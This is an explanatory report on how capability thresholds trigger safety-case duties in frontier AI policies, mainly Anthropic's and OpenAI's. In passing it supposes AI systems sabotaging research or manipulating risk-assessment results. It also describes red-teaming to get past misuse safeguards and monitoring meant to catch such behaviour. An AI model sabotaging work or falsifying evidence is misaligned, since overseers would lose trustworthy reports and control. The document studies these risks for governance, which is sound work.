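# Capability thresholds as triggers for safety case duties in frontier AI

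## What are capability thresholds and safety cases, and why combine them?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some company policies, laws and bills on frontier AI set a threshold that triggers a duty. The threshold is a specified level of dangerous capability or amount of training computation. Once a model crosses it, the developer must argue, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for its planned use.

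Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, included a rule of this kind in its safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach once it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Reaching this threshold triggered a duty to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals (goals their developers did not intend) and explained how Anthropic had reduced those risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic did not have to write this document if it made a below-threshold determination, a finding that the model had not reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) has since rewritten the policy and now publishes Risk Reports, periodic assessments of the risks of its models.

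### Kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of threshold. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its account is close to how developers use the terms.

A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Training computation is fairly easy to measure, and models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable. But as algorithms improve, developers can build a dangerous model with less computation, and some very large models may have only harmless abilities. The Forum therefore treats compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Anthropic used a related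 measure, "effective compute", in the same way. It counts better algorithms as well as raw operations, and Anthropic promised comprehensive testing for any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested one.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Such a threshold is closer to the hazard than a FLOP count is, and developers can test for it today. But it leaves out context. The same ability may be far more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a few vetted laboratories use.

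A risk threshold limits the harm itself, usually expressed as a probability and a severity. Aviation regulators, for example, limit the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and they have long records of failures to draw on. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative threshold under which an AI system's risk is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. Frontier AI has no failure record from which to calculate such a probability with any confidence.

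An outcome threshold starts from a list of results the developer will not accept, together with scenarios that could lead to them. For a scenario that ends in a biological attack, testers would check whether the model gives an attacker something that existing tools do not. Meta has adopted this approach.

Capability thresholds are the most common kind of threshold, and the Forum defends them as a compromise between what developers can measure and what they care about. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced a frontier safety framework, a policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. A drawback of the compromise is that many of these frameworks do not explicitly connect the listed abilities to real-world harm, so a reader has to infer how much risk a company accepts from its planned response.

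### What a safety case contains

A safety argument is any reasoned, evidence-backed claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case is a safety argument structured as a top claim, sub-claims, and evidence for each. The method comes from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to assure safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that following these rules did not push companies to examine the safety of the whole system.

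Buhl and colleagues list four components:

- **Objectives:** what must be true for the system to count as safe enough, for instance that risk stays below a set level.
- **Arguments:** the chain of claims that leads to the objectives. The reader assumes that the system is unsafe until the chain convinces.
- **Evidence:** test results, expert consultations, forecasts and the methods behind them.
- **Scope:** the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and with what protections.

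The scope of a safety case matters because an argument about a public chat service may not cover internal deployment, which is the developer's use of the model inside the company. The argument also does not automatically cover derivative models, which are made by modifying the original through fine-tuning, merging, distillation or other methods.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe how to argue the simplest kind of case, in which the model lacks the ability to do the harm. With their steps and the numerical objective from Buhl and colleagues, a small example looks like this:

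- **Top claim:** over the next year, this model, open to anyone with a free online account, has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
  - **Sub-claim 1:** the model cannot at present help anyone carry out a realistic plan for such an event.
    - *Evidence:* a red team (specialists who play the attacker) drew up plans and designed proxy tasks, which a model would have to master before it could be of use in those plans. The model failed the tasks even after engineers trained it on human demonstrations of them.
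  - **Sub-claim 2:** the model will still be unable to help at the end of the year.
    - *Evidence:* a forecast of the gains that users could get from better prompts, added software tools and further training. The test results leave enough room for those gains.

This is an inability argument. It depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If the engineers trained the model badly, its failures are weak evidence of inability. Clymer and colleagues add that a red team will not think of every plan, so the developer must also argue that the team is about as inventive as real attackers. The top claim is harder still to support, since a set of failed tasks does not by itself yield a probability of one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues offer their own sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case built on it would be sound, even for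 near-term systems.

Once a model can do the proxy tasks, the inability argument no longer works. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to turn next to control arguments, which hold that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model or its users from causing a catastrophe. They expect trustworthiness arguments to follow (the model could do the harm but reliably behaves as intended), and finally deference, in which humans rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have good reason to trust. They rate example arguments for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems, and none gets the top rating on all three. A capability threshold therefore tends to fall near the point where the easiest argument stops working.

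How well safety cases work in practice is uncertain, even in older industries. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider them effective, that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics blame them for a false sense of assurance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a later paper on safety cases for frontier AI, notes that the established method goes beyond the basic definition by requiring engineers to assess their confidence in the argument and to maintain the argument throughout the system's life. A single report at launch would not meet these requirements.

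### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise made in advance that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a capable model, such as misuse filters, limits on access, and protection of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

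The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example. Suppose a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The "if" is a model that could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that determined users must reliably fail to get such advice from the deployed model, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it.

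Nobody can test a model by having novices build real weapons with its help, so developers mostly use easier substitutes, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on these is probably far from having the dangerous ability, but a high score is much weaker evidence that a model has it. Some companies therefore act at an early-warning threshold, set below the actual capability threshold.

Anthropic published the first company policy of this type on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR wanted every such policy to specify the capability limits, the protections, the tests, the response if a model passed a limit too soon, and how the company would be held accountable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed late in 2023 and graded models from "low" to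 "critical". OpenAI would release only models graded "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue to develop only those graded "high" or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 named critical capability levels but, as the Carnegie Endowment observed, left the company to choose safeguards case by case. Google also promised to pause deployment or development, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning line before the safeguards were ready. This interim duty applies after the trigger and before the safety argument is complete.

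*Taking control* (2023) objected almost immediately that scaling policies presume a model safe until somebody proves otherwise, whereas the common standard in high-risk sectors is the reverse. METR presented the policies as a first step that companies could take on their own, not as a substitute for regulation. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked companies to make if-then commitments to cover the time until regulation is complete. They also asked governments to adopt rules that take effect automatically at capability milestones, and argued that developers of frontier AI should carry the burden of proof through safety cases.

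In May 2024 the idea spread from individual companies to an international summit. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai, agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds and to monitor how close their models came to them. A company would proceed with a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds; in the extreme, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The commitments are voluntary. A company may define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment context, and it assesses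 the remaining risk itself, without having to present its assessment as a safety case.

### Why a threshold and an argument together

A full safety case takes a lot of work. Buhl and colleagues distinguish the work of managing risk to the standard that a good case presupposes from the work of recording the evidence and building the argument. A regulator then has to review each case individually, which takes a lot of judgement. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the effort is worthwhile for the highest-risk systems. A threshold is a way to identify those systems. Bengio and colleagues likewise wanted to spare small, predictable models from undue bureaucracy.

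Exempting models below a threshold may save less work than it appears to. Bengio and colleagues also note that it is easier to demonstrate that a system is safe when its abilities are limited. The exempted models are therefore the ones whose safety cases would have taken the least work. Any threshold that triggers new duties also gives developers a reason to stay just under it. Economists call the resulting excess of firms or products below such a threshold "bunching".

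The stronger reason to combine them is that a threshold determines when more protection is needed but not how much is enough. A policy can fill that gap with a fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic largely did this for weapons, requiring any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them to meet predefined deployment and security standards. For misaligned goals at the AI R&D-4 threshold, it asked for an argument instead. Buhl and colleagues explain that a list may not work for advanced systems because people understand those systems poorly and safeguards are changing quickly, so a specific promise made today may turn out to be the wrong one. The developer can instead promise that its safeguards will be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, and use a safety case to show that they are.

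Companies have moved some way in this direction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a capability threshold followed by a test of whether the safeguards have made deployment or further training acceptable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that frameworks commonly call for a capability evaluation first and then, once safeguards are in place, an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case. It adds that there is no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

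The rule can also win political support from people who disagree about how soon AI will have dangerous abilities. People who expect these abilities soon can support it because they expect it to require real protections soon, and people who think the abilities are remote can support it because they expect to pay for little beyond testing. METR made this argument explicitly, on the condition that the tests are accurate enough, which is a demanding condition. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2023 that evaluations could sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but could not reliably rule one out.

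For the same reason, a model below the threshold still needs some argument. Buhl and colleagues accept that a safety case could center on showing that a model is below a threshold, provided the developer also justifies the threshold and explains why models below it are safe enough to deploy. Anthropic's 2025 policy required part of this argument. Before a model could stay under the lighter standard, staff had to write a report making "an affirmative case" that the model was far enough from the threshold.

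## What does the threshold settle, and what is left to the argument?

A capability threshold determines when a developer must make a safety argument, which then has to establish whether the model is safe enough to use. Someone has to set the threshold, measure the model, decide whether it has crossed the threshold, build the argument, judge it, and act on the result. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary policies, the company has the final say at each step, although outsiders contribute some tests and reviews.

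### Setting the threshold

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them. No formal standard of proof applies. The company picks the capability that it thinks would call for more protection.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a more principled method, which starts from the harm:

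1. Define a risk threshold. For example, the chance that criminals use the model to cause a stated amount of damage must not rise by more than a stated number of percentage points.
2. Build a risk model, which is a map of the routes from a model's abilities to the harm. Nobody can list every route, so a company would begin with a few important ones.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit unless the company added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

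This method puts different hazards on one scale, so that a company does not accidentally accept far more risk from hacking than from biological weapons. It also makes the company consider how likely harm is. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause great harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it.

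The risk limit is a choice about values, and regulators in other industries have chosen very differently. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The UK Health and Safety Commission treated a yearly chance of one in a million as acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment treated one in a billion as unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. A company that started from the Swiss figure would set a much lower capability threshold.

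*Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggested attaching yearly risk figures to Anthropic's safety tiers. If a company chose a yearly risk of one in 10,000 for its fourth tier, the third would begin at one in a million. These figures refer to the risk before safeguards, which fits the two-part design well, because the threshold concerns how dangerous the model would be without safeguards and the argument concerns how dangerous it is with them.

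Koessler and colleagues advise companies to let risk estimates inform the threshold but not determine it, because the estimates are still unreliable and a company that wants a high threshold has a reason to underestimate the risk. They suggest assigning each stage of an attack to a different assessor, which makes the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

### From expected harm to a threshold

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempted this kind of derivation with actual figures. They wanted to find minimum thresholds that all companies could share. Their basic formula is:

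*expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success*

They apply the formula to each route of attack, count only the harm that AI adds, and sum the routes. They then multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, through which any customer can send requests to the model. It is 2 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify, and close to 0 for a model that stays inside the company.

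Anterola and colleagues assume that large companies would face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year without AI. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 10 percent, or 5,000 attempts. If 60 percent of these succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion a year. For a public API, they estimate that ten such routes to harm would add a total of $67.9 billion a year.

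They compare this total, $67.9 billion a year, with $1 billion, a figure from Californian and New York legislation on catastrophic AI risk. To bring the total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public API gives them. The comparison is loose because the Californian figure refers to a single incident, while the total covers a year of mostly small ones.

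The cyber figure is tentative. It depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the individual routes to add up to that total. They have no measurements to support the release factors, and they leave out the help AI gives defenders.

The paper's calculation also gives little guidance on where to set a threshold for hacking ability, because models with weaker and stronger hacking skills both end up far above $1 billion. About 73 percent of the total comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and email fraud, so a model that never completes a full simulated break-in would still add about $49.9 billion a year.

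Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a test result. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. No model from before 2026 completed all 32, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Under the proposal, a model crosses the threshold once its completion rate is distinguishable from zero, which is easier to defend than a cut-off such as 5 percent.

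The same formula yields no figure for biological weapons. An attacker would have to plan the attack, acquire materials, enhance the agent, prepare it, deliver it and evade detection, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Cybercrime leaves records that researchers can use to correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so the number of attempts, the success rate and the casualties are all hypothetical.

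The tests are also weaker. Models already score near the maximum on planning questions, but acquisition, preparation and delivery depend on materials and hands-on skill, and nobody has published agreed estimates of how much AI helps with those steps. The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic's trials with human participants. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' protocol scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, the second just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Without confidence intervals, all of these differences could be noise.

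Anterola and colleagues based their proposed threshold for automated AI research on the companies' own wording, not on an estimate of harm. The threshold is progress at least five times faster than the past trend, sustained for at least three months. They calculated that Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend.

### Measuring the model

The developer's staff usually run the tests, sometimes with outside help, and compare the model's scores on substitute tasks with a cut-off.

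*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how much effort testers should put into eliciting a model's capabilities. At the most demanding standard, they keep improving the prompts, software tools and extra training until further work brings little gain. A threshold that concerns unskilled attackers may require less effort. Even the best testers can fail to elicit everything the model can do, because others, such as a government, may have better training data.

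A threshold is also incomplete unless it specifies the computing budget. Anterola and colleagues report that performance on the simulated network improved by up to 59 percent when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), with no sign of levelling off.

Testing that under-elicits a model's ability can miss that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is 60 on some scale and a model's true ability is 62. Testing under-elicits by 5 points on average, so the model's scores center on 57, and they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4. The threshold is 0.75 standard deviations above the average score, so the test misses the crossing about 77 percent of the time.

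Now suppose the developer acts at an early-warning threshold of 52. This is 1.25 standard deviations below 57, so the test misses the model only about 11 percent of the time. The cost is some false alarms. A model with a true ability of 50 sets off the warning about 4 percent of the time, and models closer to the real threshold do so much more often:

| True ability (invented) | Chance of scoring at least 60 | Chance of scoring at least 52 |
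|---|---|---|
| 50 | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 56 | 1% | 40% |
| 62 | 23% | 89% |
| 66 | 60% | 99% |

Repeating the test makes a missed crossing more likely if the threshold stays at 60. The average of four independent runs has a standard deviation of 2, and the developer would then miss the crossing about 93 percent of the time, because the averages cluster more tightly around a value that is too low. The early-warning threshold works here because its 8-point margin is larger than the 5-point shortfall. If testing fell short by 12 points, the developer would miss the crossing about 69 percent of the time even with the threshold at 52. In practice nobody knows the size of the shortfall. Goemans and colleagues also recommend conservative thresholds as protection against abilities that testing fails to reveal, but how well they protect depends on how accurately the shortfall is estimated.

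### Deciding whether the model has crossed

Someone then has to judge from the scores whether the model has crossed the threshold. At Anthropic, staff discuss in each Risk Report whether they believe a model has done so, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. The Frontier Model Forum lists how to make this judgment among the field's open questions.

In the invented example, a score of 57 proves neither that the model has reached 60 nor that it is safely below 60. The effect of such an unclear result depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a model under the lighter standard to be far enough from the thresholds, so an unclear result counted against the developer.

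OpenAI required less evidence to take precautions with a model called Astra than to conclude that it met a capability threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the company's Critical threshold for hacking, and OpenAI tightened its monitoring and security on that basis. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. Taking precautions before the formal finding is reasonable if a false alarm does much less harm than failing to notice that a model has crossed the threshold.

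A serious objection to this design is that deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is itself a safety judgement. One of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons depended on whether a model could "significantly help" certain attackers. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its published assessment of Claude Opus 4.7, conceded that "many models already" do so if the words are read literally, but added that this reading does not match the risk it had in mind. To apply the intended meaning, staff have to consider who would use the model, for what, and with what result, and a safety argument has to address the same questions. Buhl and colleagues build their sketch of a safety case from a list of capability limits, with evidence that the model crosses none of them. A below-threshold determination can therefore be a safety argument without being called one, and it may get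 less scrutiny.

The people who decide whether a model is below the threshold also have an interest in the answer. In an online discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic pointed out that a chief executive has strong incentives to deploy. Another participant replied that the chief executive only approves or rejects a report arguing that the model is below the threshold. This reply does little to address the concern if approving the report amounts to deciding that the model is safe.

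Defenders of thresholds can reply that even a rough threshold settles when scrutiny starts. The Frontier Model Forum describes thresholds as marking when a model warrants "deeper inspection" and warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without them. A company that sets the threshold before it sees the results has less room to explain them away. Outsiders also don't have to judge a model's overall safety to check whether it completed a simulated break-in. If the threshold is too low, the main drawback is that the company has to make an argument that wasn't needed.

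This reply works well for thresholds that are low and easy to measure, but badly for a phrase like "significantly help", which a company's staff may interpret after seeing what the model can do. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make strong arguments instead, and acknowledges that they may disagree about what a good argument looks like.

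### Building the argument

The developer writes the argument, which below the threshold is an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues work through an example safety case in which the developer claims that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They separate familiar kinds of attack from new ones, which testers cannot list in advance. For the new kinds, the developer relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline quickly.

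For familiar attacks, the developer tests the easiest ways to cause serious harm. If the model cannot help with these, it probably cannot help with harder ones. In one scenario, a technically capable person without security expertise wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tests the model on hacking puzzles and must show that the model would not raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

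Besides thorough elicitation, this requires that the puzzles predict success in real attacks and that the developer knows how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons the argument could fail. One is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on.

Once the model does well on such tasks, the developer needs a different argument. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from a model whose dangerous ability the developer has already confirmed. Their hypothetical developer argues that safeguards keep the added risk below a set level:

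1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents a route to large-scale harm.
2. A red team tries to get the protected model to fulfil them. The developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests succeed.
3. The developer adds time for obstacles that it tests separately, such as opening a new account after a ban.
4. A calculation called an uplift model combines these times with estimates of how long amateurs would keep trying. It gives the risk that the protected model adds to a world without it.

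If getting around the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, most amateurs gain nothing from using the model. The evidence for safety is now attackers' failure to get past the safeguards, rather than the model's failure at dangerous tasks. The developer must therefore show that the red team is more competent than real amateurs, that the safeguards under test are no stronger than the deployed ones, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

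This kind of argument also goes out of date faster, since someone may find a new way around the safeguards at any time. The developer therefore keeps testing after release and estimates the risk far enough ahead to respond in time, for example a month. It repairs the safeguards or restricts access before the risk passes the limit.

Crossing the threshold only partly changes the argument. The template covers only amateurs with less than $30,000, and the developer must separately claim that the model adds no comparable risk in any other way. For skilled groups, that claim may still rest on an inability argument. The threshold also sets the new argument's target, which is to reduce the risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards.

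When a threshold is set early, the first safety argument required above it may also rest on the model's inability to cause serious harm. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could plausibly sabotage important work. It expects the argument there to be fairly simple at first and to "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the danger becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on the model's access, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive people. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that developers cannot prove a model's behavior analytically, so all these arguments depend on testing.

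### Judging the argument and acting on it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Models at the High threshold need these safeguards before deployment, and models at the Critical threshold also need them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic writes that third parties would ideally determine which developers must make an argument and whether it is good enough.

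Neither "sufficiently minimize" nor Anthropic's phrase "strong argument" comes with a required level of confidence. A critic of OpenAI's policy complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear "what level of assurance would suffice". The templates leave part of this problem open. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are either true or false, whereas real developers would be more or less confident in each. For example, if an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and the developer is 95 percent confident in each, it should be only about 60 percent confident in the whole argument.

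A developer whose argument falls short can add safeguards and test again, release the model to fewer people, or hold it back. Releasing it only to vetted customers may be acceptable where a public release is not, though Anterola and colleagues insist that the developer must measure how well the vetting keeps attackers out. Anthropic no longer promises unconditionally to wait for a strong argument. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

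OpenAI now wants some of this work to happen earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". Under this proposal, a developer would have to present part of its argument before the model's final abilities were known.

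## What do AI developers' own policies require when a threshold is crossed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attach different duties to a crossed threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards that reduce the risk enough, and Google DeepMind must have a safety case. Anthropic must carry out a list of planned measures and publish an assessment of the risk. It also recommends that every developer at the threshold make a "strong argument" for safety, but promises to do so itself only under certain conditions. Each company wrote its own policy and can change it.

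### Anthropic's move from affirmative case to strong argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to protect a model's weights against non-state thieves and write an affirmative case if the model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. The case had to include evidence on the model's capabilities and alignment, a description of monitoring and other safeguards, and the overall reasoning. A higher threshold, AI R&D-5, covered models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to protect the weights against theft by states, and it expected to have to write another affirmative case.

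Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced the two thresholds with one and dropped the duty to write an affirmative case. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, point out that the new threshold matched Anthropic's previous definition of AI R&D-5. The trigger therefore moved up, since a model that could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher would have crossed the lower of the old thresholds but not necessarily the new one.

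Anthropic has amended the policy four times since then. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the current text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds, set out in three columns: the threshold, Anthropic's own plan, and its recommendation for the whole industry. In shortened form:

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan, whatever others do | What every developer should argue |
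|---|---|---|
| **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. | Keep protections at least as strong as today's: misuse filters, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, continual attempts to break the filters, and security controls. | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. |
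| **New chemical and biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists who could design such a weapon. | Extend the same protections to more kinds of use. Identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise policymakers on detection and response. | The same, but for well-funded and well-staffed attackers too. |
| **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on AI systems that have enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make serious sabotage plausible. | Describe the systems' capabilities, behavior, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports. | The systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. |
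| **Automated research.** Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. | Fund ambitious security projects, log and analyze all critical development work, assess alignment systematically, improve internal attacks on the safeguards, and report on all of this. | No user, thief or company insider will become significantly more able to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. |

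For known weapons and misaligned AI, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommendation but doesn't guarantee this. It makes no such prediction for new weapons or automated research, where the recommendation probably calls for security at about Level 4 on the RAND Corporation's scale. Williams and Freund describe that level as protection against theft by state-level attackers. For new weapons, Anthropic promises only to match or exceed its present protections, which it originally designed against non-state thieves. Its promises therefore fall furthest short of its recommendations at the thresholds that call for protection against state-level attackers.

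Anthropic used to require itself to make an affirmative case, which dealt only with misaligned goals. The strong argument it now recommends, but does not require, for automated research is better and would cover much more. A developer would also have to account for outside attackers and its own staff, including its chief executive. It would have to consider whether the evidence was trustworthy, because by then AI systems might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be able to manipulate the results.

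### When research counts as automated

The second way to reach the automated research threshold depends on progress doubling, which Anthropic defines as one year bringing as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computation and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective computation then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 in two, so progress has doubled if effective computation grows by a factor of about 81 in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

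Anthropic must observe or expect this doubling relative to both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not treat the threshold as crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace of progress constant. It wants the threshold to mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. That is a reasonable definition of such an acceleration, but it means the hazard that the affirmative case addressed can arise before the threshold is crossed. A company could hand most of its research to AI systems, giving them many chances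 to sabotage it, without any doubling of progress. Version 3.4 covers this situation under misaligned AI, where Anthropic's own plan consists of reporting.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met the automated research threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The middle column therefore now applies. Anthropic is to achieve what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which AI systems search comprehensive logs of its development work for security threats and for worrying behavior by people or other AI systems.

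According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed one item on the list, a goal for internal red-teaming, on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards and, between April and September, compared the results with those of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to do the same. The goal covered filters against chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison used the biological ones. The achievement is therefore narrower than the policy's wording, which refers to Anthropic's deployment safeguards in general.

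### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. In the policy, Anthropic writes that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

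This reasoning leads to what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, in which a developer argues that its own models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already impose. The argument can be reasonable for each developer but dangerous when all of them rely on it. Suppose one poorly protected model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and each further model of the same kind adds 0.1 points. If five developers release one each, the total is 1.4 points, yet each can truthfully report that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only 0.1 points. If all five therefore keep their models available, the risk stays at 1.4 points.

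Version 3.4 partly guards against this. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also set out any benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and press for regulation.

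An appendix to the policy then lists three situations in which competitors' conduct creates a commitment. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which means models that cross the automated research threshold:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
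- **Competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument. It will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost it no more than it cost the competitor. It will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

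These commitments don't cover the most dangerous situation, in which several companies have highly capable models and one of them has poor safeguards. In that situation, Anthropic has no duty to wait for a strong argument. The omission follows from the collective-action reasoning, since Anthropic thinks a pause by one company could do harm there.

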